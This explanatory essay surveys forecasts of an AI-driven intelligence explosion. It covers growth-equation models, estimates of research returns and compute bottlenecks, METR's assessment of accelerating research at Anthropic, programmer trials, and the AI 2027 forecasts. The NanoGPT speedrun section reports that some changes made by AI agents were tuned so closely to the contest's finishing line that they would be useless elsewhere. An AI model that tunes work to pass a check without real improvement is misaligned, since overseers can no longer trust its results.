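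Recent forecasts have often underestimated how soon AI would reach specific achievements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts on AI gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with outstanding records gave 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need more than two decades to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Li and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated argument about the one on the equations of fluid flow, and that the institute that offers the prizes described the problem as apparently settled.

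Other forecasts expected progress too soon. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than a quarter of that. The broadest forecasts, such as Simon's, have mostly been too early. A claim about all work is wrong as long as humans keep an advantage in any one kind, whereas a specific achievement needs only one success. Researchers can therefore predict progress in mathematics too late and still predict the end of all human advantages too early.

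Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how fast a careful estimate can go out of date. In January she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. She had extended METR's long-run trend and added a little in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. She also doubted that METR could build enough new tasks to measure a horizon that long.

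## The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion

A trend line does not show what keeps a trend going, and von Foerster's forecast failed because the cause of population growth changed. People who expect an intelligence explosion say the cause will be a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do the research faster. Economists model such loops with an equation in which the date of an explosion depends on a few numbers that researchers can try to measure.

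Most of this work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which the amount of computing hardware stays fixed and all the gains come from better algorithms, data and code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this kind because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

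### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much work it gets out of a given computer. Let E be research effort, measured in researchers. The usual equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

The left side is the speed at which the software improves. On the right, λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. λ is lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, software that has become twice as good improves at half the percentage rate, so the number of researchers has to keep growing to hold that rate steady.

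A human workforce can't double every few months, but an AI workforce could. If an improvement halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, a company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. So if AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, or E = kA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β and c = k^λ.

The growth rate is now c · A^ε, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε. Researchers usually state the result in terms of the returns ratio, r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when ε is above zero.

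- If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growing workforce, and the growth rate falls.
- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, and A grows exponentially.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at a definite date.

The date is easiest to find by following 1/A^ε instead of A. According to the equation, this quantity falls by the same amount, εc, every month. It therefore reaches zero after a finite time, at which point A is infinite. If the growth rate at the start is g, the wait is

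T = 1/(εg).

### Working out the date

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. They also cite an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. The growth rate is then ln 2 / 4.5, or 0.154 a month, and the blow-up is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 17, months away. Other values of ε give very different times.

| ε | Improvement after one year | After two years | A becomes infinite |
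|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 26-fold | – | After about 17 months |
| 0.1 | 7.7-fold | 100-fold | After about 65 months |
| 0 | 6.3-fold | 40-fold | Never |
| −0.1 | 5.5-fold | 23-fold | Never |

*Growth of software quality when it starts by doubling every 4.5 months*

The last three rows differ little after a year, although only one leads to an infinity. A year of measurements might therefore fail to show whether ε was slightly above or below zero. The bottom row also shows that progress without an explosion need not be slow.

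Chan and colleagues also give a figure of 17 months, but for when progress becomes at least ten times as fast as today. With ε = 0.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and they add up the first nine. Li and colleagues point out that including all the later doublings gives 19 months. This is longer than the 17 months in the table because 4.5 months is the length of the whole first doubling in this sum, but the pace at the very start in the table.

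The infinity marks the point where the model breaks down. In the first row, the software is about 370 times as good as at the start 50 days before that point, and about 134,000 times as good five days before it. Later doublings would take hours, then minutes. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems one after another and that hardware speed is limited. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits. The earlier date, when progress becomes ten times as fast, is more useful. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks. In the first row, this happens after 15 months.

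### Estimating r from little data

Researchers can estimate r from past growth. If progress was steady while the number of researchers rose, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research workforce at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07.

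Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, most of which come from other parts of AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI models in use (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the five ranges excludes values below 1. Li and colleagues illustrated how such uncertainty affects the date of the blow-up by turning the second computer-vision range into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the blow-up has a 50% chance of coming within about 17 months and a 15% chance of taking more than five years.

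The date of the blow-up depends on λ as well as r, but we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth. With λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli and Ord both assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. Keeping r at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 reduces ε to 0.28 and delays the blow-up from about 17 months to about 23.

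The measurements are rough. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose results Chan and colleagues average, measured the number of researchers in a field by counting people who had published papers in it. A narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing.

A more serious problem is that computing power grew along with the research workforce, so some progress that looks like better software may have depended on bigger computers. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Tadepalli cites, traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700, and the remaining changes account for a factor of 2.6. Using only the 2.6-fold gain in Tadepalli's calculation would make r about 0.1. Using the highest of Tadepalli's four estimates of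 efficiency growth, which is based on the falling price of running AI models, would make r about 1.4.

Some errors probably make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as further training or better tools. Past data therefore make an r above 1 plausible but do not establish it.

### When people still do part of the research

E is proportional to A only if AI does all of the research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the research as a whole can go at most ten times as fast, however fast AI does the rest. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms, which cannot run faster than their slowest part allows.

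Chan and colleagues accept that such tasks could limit progress, but reply that the limit might keep rising. They cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite bottlenecks. They also acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If AI could do everything researchers do, that output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's.

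The dates above start from today's pace of progress, so they leave out any jump in speed when this workforce takes over. If the takeover immediately doubled that pace, every blow-up in the first table would come in half the time. Even if r turned out to be below 1, full automation could speed up progress sharply before it began to slow.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a workforce a hundred times as large might not be able to run any more experiments. Whether this limits progress depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

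Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace research effort in the growth equation with a combination of the two inputs. Let L be the number of researchers, K the computing power for research and γ the weight on computing power. Effort is then

E = (γ·K^s + (1 − γ)·L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The middle column of the table shows what happens if the two inputs start at the same level with equal weight and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold.

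| σ | Rise in research effort | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (0.5 in this example) | 2-fold | β < 0 |
| 1 | 10-fold | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Above 1 (2 in this example) | 30-fold | λ > β, or r > 1 |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the effort. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because progress would accelerate without limit even with a constant number of human researchers. With σ at 1 and equal weights, r would have to be above 2, which is higher than any central estimate in the table of r values. An r above 1 is enough only when σ is above 1.

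To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. If a company buys much more computing power per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, computing power is a good substitute for staff. This method gave σ = 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion if r is above 1.

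They then tried a second version that counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grew, each such experiment needed more computing power. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Both estimates come from the same 27 data points, one for each company and year, and many of the inputs are guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but if it were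 correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer so much. The study therefore shows how much depends on σ, but not whether σ is above or below 1.

AI researchers might get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. People can already predict some properties of a large model from much smaller ones. A one-time improvement in these predictions would not remove the limit, but continued improvement might. AI could also choose its experiments more carefully. Both possibilities depend partly on judgement, the part of AI research ability that is hardest to measure.

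Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make up for the shortage where results are quick to check, as they often are in AI research, but it helps less in fields such as biology.

### More efficient AI and more capable AI

The growth equation treats one excellent researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could replace an outstanding AI researcher. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

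An intelligence explosion requires fast progress in both AI's efficiency and its capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people still hold up the work. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. In this model AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. This partly answers the objection that an explosion would require full automation.

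Tadepalli calculates a separate returns ratio for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1. The ratio for efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier. For the capability ratio, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Together, these imply that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then subtracts the growth that came from extra computing power and gets a capability ratio of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

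To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. The ranges are too rough for Tadepalli to treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

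The capability figure relies on the strong assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But GPT-5 always completed some tasks of about two hours and always failed others. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion harder, and the possibility of AI with much better research judgement than people, which could make one easier.

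### Retraining and other delays

The growth equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company must first train, test and deploy a new model, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more.

Ord shows that this delay rules out an infinity. If each trip around the loop takes at least a minimum time, only a finite number of trips can finish before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total by then is finite, however large the improvements are.

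In Yudkowsky's example, computer speed becomes infinite after four years only because each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting from two years. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first four would still take 45 months, but the fifth would take three months instead of one and a half. After four years the computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed would double every three months.

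Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the growth equation itself. They assume that the AI workforce depends on the software of some months earlier, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on current software. With any fixed delay, A never becomes infinite, no matter how high r is, but it can still grow very fast. If r is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the number of times the software has doubled will itself eventually double about every 6.4 months.

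Developers can shorten the loop, for example by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Ord doubts they can bring the time it takes anywhere near zero. An AI agent might rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes it good at research, so such gains would soon run out. He thinks it quite plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off.

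Progress can be fast without becoming infinite, so ruling out an infinity is only modestly reassuring. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, each year would still bring as much progress as ten years did before.

Companies could also slow the loop by using some of their AI researchers for other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues find that diverting a constant share of the workforce only postpones the blow-up. With λ at 1.40, diverting half delays it from about 17 months to 44. The share would have to keep rising to turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, reaching 47% when AI was ten times as capable as today and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable.

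### Discoveries that arrive at random

Research advances unevenly, and a single discovery can be worth months of routine work. In the model by Li and colleagues, the random timing of discoveries affects how precisely anyone can predict the date of an explosion, but not whether one happens, which still depends on whether r is above 1.

| Each discovery improves the software by | Average wait, in months | 90% range, in months | Chance of blow-up within a year |
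|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

*Time until the blow-up with ε = 0.39*

Even someone who knew r exactly could not give a precise date if progress came in large steps. If each discovery doubles the quality of the software, the standard deviation of the remaining wait is 37% of its average. This percentage stays the same however close the event is, because after each discovery the process starts again in the same form, only faster.

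Suppose a safety measure takes a year to put in place and must have a 95% chance of being ready in time. If each discovery doubles the software's quality, work on the measure would have to begin while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. If the loop started at today's doubling time of 4.5 months, it would already be too late to have that 95% chance.

Small discoveries would also give more warning. If each discovery brought a 1% improvement, an observer who saw every one could tell an explosion from steady growth after about 6.6 months, leaving about ten months of warning on average. With improvements of 100%, this would take 17 months and leave less than two months of warning. Real observers see far fewer of the discoveries, and nobody has measured the typical size of a discovery.

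### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues that people who predict a singularity have not given good enough reasons to expect such growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times as high after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs much stronger support than an argument that it could happen.

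One of his main reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of research on chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued only because companies put far more effort into research.

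The growth equation already accounts for diminishing returns through β, and the chip figures suggest that they need not stop the feedback loop. If research became 18 times less productive while progress stayed steady, effort must have risen about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, so an industry can have severe diminishing returns and still have an r far above 1. However, the comparison is too favorable to the software loop, because the research effort behind those chips included equipment as well as people, and software researchers with a fixed supply of hardware could not add equipment in the same way.

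Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the more of them engineers pack together, the harder it is to keep the chip from overheating. A software explosion would not require better chips, but algorithms have limits too, and computer scientists have already worked on some algorithms for decades.

He also notes that in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence depends on A in the same way, an explosion would bring less than the growth equation implies. In the case with ε = 0.39, a 370-fold improvement over 15 months would amount to 8.5 equal steps in intelligence, compared with 3.3 over the same period at today's pace.

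Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale, though, as with time horizons. Ord points out that a steady rise in a player's chess rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The loop can also run on a growing number of equally good AI researchers, without each one becoming much more intelligent, although Tadepalli's objection about outstanding researchers then applies.

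Thorstad's most important objection is that a period of fast growth is not evidence that fast growth will last. He criticises Chalmers for supporting his third premise with a single example, the computer pioneer Alan Turing. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in the machines they could design. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

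Estimates of r are better evidence than the example of one famous person, but they too describe only the past. Ord agrees that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't explode. Researchers would have to know how r changes as AI improves, and the data are barely good enough to estimate it once.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and faces weaker objections. It also defends the strong growth assumptions, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth can occur.

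The more modest claim that AI progress could be very fast for a few years is easier to defend. With ε = 0.39, progress becomes ten times as fast once software has improved 370-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger gain between 2012 and 2023, although most of it depended on scale. A few years of such progress therefore need not take AI research far beyond the range of improvement it has already seen. Reaching superintelligence in Chalmers's sense might require r to stay above 1 for much longer, and Thorstad's criticism is much harder to answer in that case.

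## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The growth equation shows what could happen if AI did all of the research. To tell whether anything like that has begun, researchers need to measure how fast AI research moves today and how much of that speed comes from AI. AI companies hold most of the relevant data, and in 2026 one of them let outsiders look at it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

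A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on released and unreleased models, training runs, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did in the year and a half before. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

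The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. The score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since then (凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026). METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

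When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the combined data a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

The evidence for a speedup also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos came out, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models contradict that reading, but only Anthropic and its invited visitors can test them.

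METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers growth in the computing power used for experiments a likely cause.

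Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, so it is best treated as the opinion of well-informed observers. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. To avoid helping other AI developers, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

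Anthropic's view was closer to METR's than its public statements suggested. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in a private version that METR read was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

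If AI did speed up progress, it did so mainly by making human researchers faster, rather than by improving itself without them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that the researchers would have to be far more than twice as fast. She estimates the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. A tenfold uplift is worth more than ten times the staff, because ten people working on one problem get in each other's way. She compares a tenfold uplift to living through ten working days for every day that passes in the outside world.

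Her argument starts from effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. She takes a doubling of progress on the index to mean that effective compute is growing at twice its old percentage rate.

**From overall progress to software.** Suppose training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Better software then has to supply all of the extra progress. If software used to account for a share f of progress, it must now improve

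1 + 1/f

times as fast. With f at one half, that is 3 times as fast, and with f at two thirds it is 2.5 times. Cotra also gives 2.5 to 3, and then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments count about equally and can partly replace each other, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment computing has stayed on its old path, labour must supply the whole speed-up, and a 2- to 3-fold speed-up in software progress requires a 4- to 9-fold uplift in labour.

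The result depends heavily on giving labour and experiment computing equal weight. If labour has weight w and computing has weight 1 − w, a speed-up of s in software requires an uplift of s^(1/w).

| Weight of labour | Uplift needed for software twice as fast | Uplift needed for software three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1/2 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 27 |

Tadepalli's point about experiments also applies here. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as its old trend implied, the values in the middle row would fall to between 2 and 4.5.

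Cotra's formula also sets σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 1. With σ at 0.5 and equal starting inputs, as in the earlier example, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so it could not triple the pace of software progress. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against a σ that low, provided METR is right about AI's share and the computing power used for experiments did not grow much faster than before.

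Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Human staff and computing used to grow just quickly enough to make up for the loss of easy ideas. They are still growing at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift today, after several months of accelerated progress, might be about 10, though she calls this very uncertain.

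The estimate would be much lower if METR's 1.4 were the right starting point. With software supplying half of past progress, it would need to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the uplift before the third step would be about 3.2. Choosing between Anthropic's models and everyone's models therefore changes the estimate by almost a factor of three.

Cotra notes that her estimate of about 10 is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because her assumptions could have produced anything from 3 to 30, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

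### Surveys and trials

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says the coding speed-up reported by Anthropic employees rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, with the later figure taken from an April 2026 survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the later figure would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its current situation and one without AI in which every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and thought the answers provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way they were framed.

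METR had reason to distrust such survey answers. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed that it had cut their time by 20%, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. The slowdown is out of date, since they used models several generations older than today's, but their misjudgment is still a good reason to want more than a survey.

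When METR tried to repeat the trial, the new data suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because better AI had skewed which programmers and tasks were included. Programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they would sometimes have to work without it, and some who did join withheld tasks they did not want to do by hand. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most. A trial inside an AI company would have the same problem, and managers would also have to accept slower research in the group without AI.

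### Code and completed tasks

Counting lines of code avoids the problem of self-deception but is a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. More code also doesn't help researchers decide what to test or make sense of a surprising result.

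Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents alone make an individual Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive (METR's *Notes* summarises the argument). A simple example gives a similar number. If code accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work, and more code can partly make up for less of everything else, as in Cotra's formula, then eight times the code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. If code accounts for half, the multiplier is 2.8. These multipliers are far below 8 but far above what METR's trials measured.

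In November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. If a researcher's job consisted only of such tasks, and checking the agents' work took no time, the researcher would still have to do the other 54% and could finish the job about 1.9 times as fast. The true gain could be higher, because agents can also help with tasks they cannot finish and run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, but this success rate alone does not support a figure like 10.

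OpenAI published a broader study of its research the same month. It tracks how much staff use agents and how that compares with labour costs, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run, and the company's version of Epoch AI's index. The index is the most useful of these for judging a feedback loop, because a company could run many more experiments without its models improving any faster.

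### What agents achieve on their own

METR has also compared the cost of human and AI research directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

People appear to need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI's estimates of the effort behind each record. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. METR then gave several models up to $10,000 each for computing and model use, and let them work on the contest's 78th record for up to five days.

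Every model seemed to make progress at first, but when METR reran the solutions, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. A 1.5% gain costs about $3,750 at the human rate, so Opus 4.8 was less than half as cost-effective as a person over the whole run.

METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more with a smaller budget, and the person would achieve more with a larger one. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend strongly on the cost of human work, which METR knows only roughly. If a 1% improvement by people costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

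The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes were tuned so closely to the contest's finishing line that they would be useless elsewhere. Other changes were sound, such as a better way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by studying its own training logs.

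These results fit METR's finding that AI at Anthropic could not yet make major contributions alone, but they are also consistent with AI greatly helping the people who use it. METR tested agents without human partners, in a setup that it considers wasteful, and Anthropic has since had stronger models.

The contest also bears on two of Cotra's assumptions. One contestant said the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power. That would put labour's weight well above one half, but the contest's model is tiny, and experiments at a leading company cost far more. A 1% gain took people about as much work when training lasted three minutes as when it lasted one and a half, so ideas had hardly become harder to find over that range, and β was close to zero. If the same were true at Anthropic, Cotra's third step would add almost nothing, but METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

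### AI 2027 and its critic

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies on this kind of evidence more than anyone else. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027, then speeds up research until superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

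The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but that a later date was more likely than not, because their probabilities had a long tail of late years. Many readers mistook 2027 for the group's central estimate. The forecasters' median dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply, were 2028, 2030 and 2033. In a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*, one of the forecasters explained that the 2028 and 2033 medians came from people who had not written the scenario.

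One of the methods behind those dates extrapolated METR's time horizon to the level required for a superhuman coder. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of this method. The forecasters had given a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, and the horizon then becomes infinite.

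titotal objected that on such a curve the present state of AI hardly matters. Suppose the goal is a time horizon of 20,000 hours, or ten years of work. Starting from one hour, the curve gets there in 35 months. Starting from one second, it takes 42. AI that was 3,600 times worse would thus delay the date by only seven months, whereas with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months the delay would be more than four years. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly when extended backwards, and that the forecasters had too little data to choose such an unusual shape.

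Eli Lifland, who had built much of the model, accepted several of the corrections and revised it. He still defended the idea of shrinking doubling times, arguing that later doublings could be easier because an AI that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one. He also argued that people who have to make plans will rely on some date anyway, and that a rough model with visible assumptions is better than a guess.

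Lifland has a point about the value of explicit models, since nobody could have found the faults titotal identified in a guess. But the dispute about the curve was never resolved. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues still listed it as a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizons, because people disagree strongly about the curve's shape and different shapes lead to vastly different dates.

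### How the forecasts have moved

The group released a new model in December 2025. It tracks effective compute as AI first learns to do all of the coding and then acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. At every stage, AI's contribution feeds back into the speed of software progress. The new model gave later dates than the previous one because it assumed less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo's median estimate was late 2029 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

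*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that this median had moved to mid-2028 by April 2026. Kokotajlo had reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which shows how much such forecasts still depend on personal judgement.

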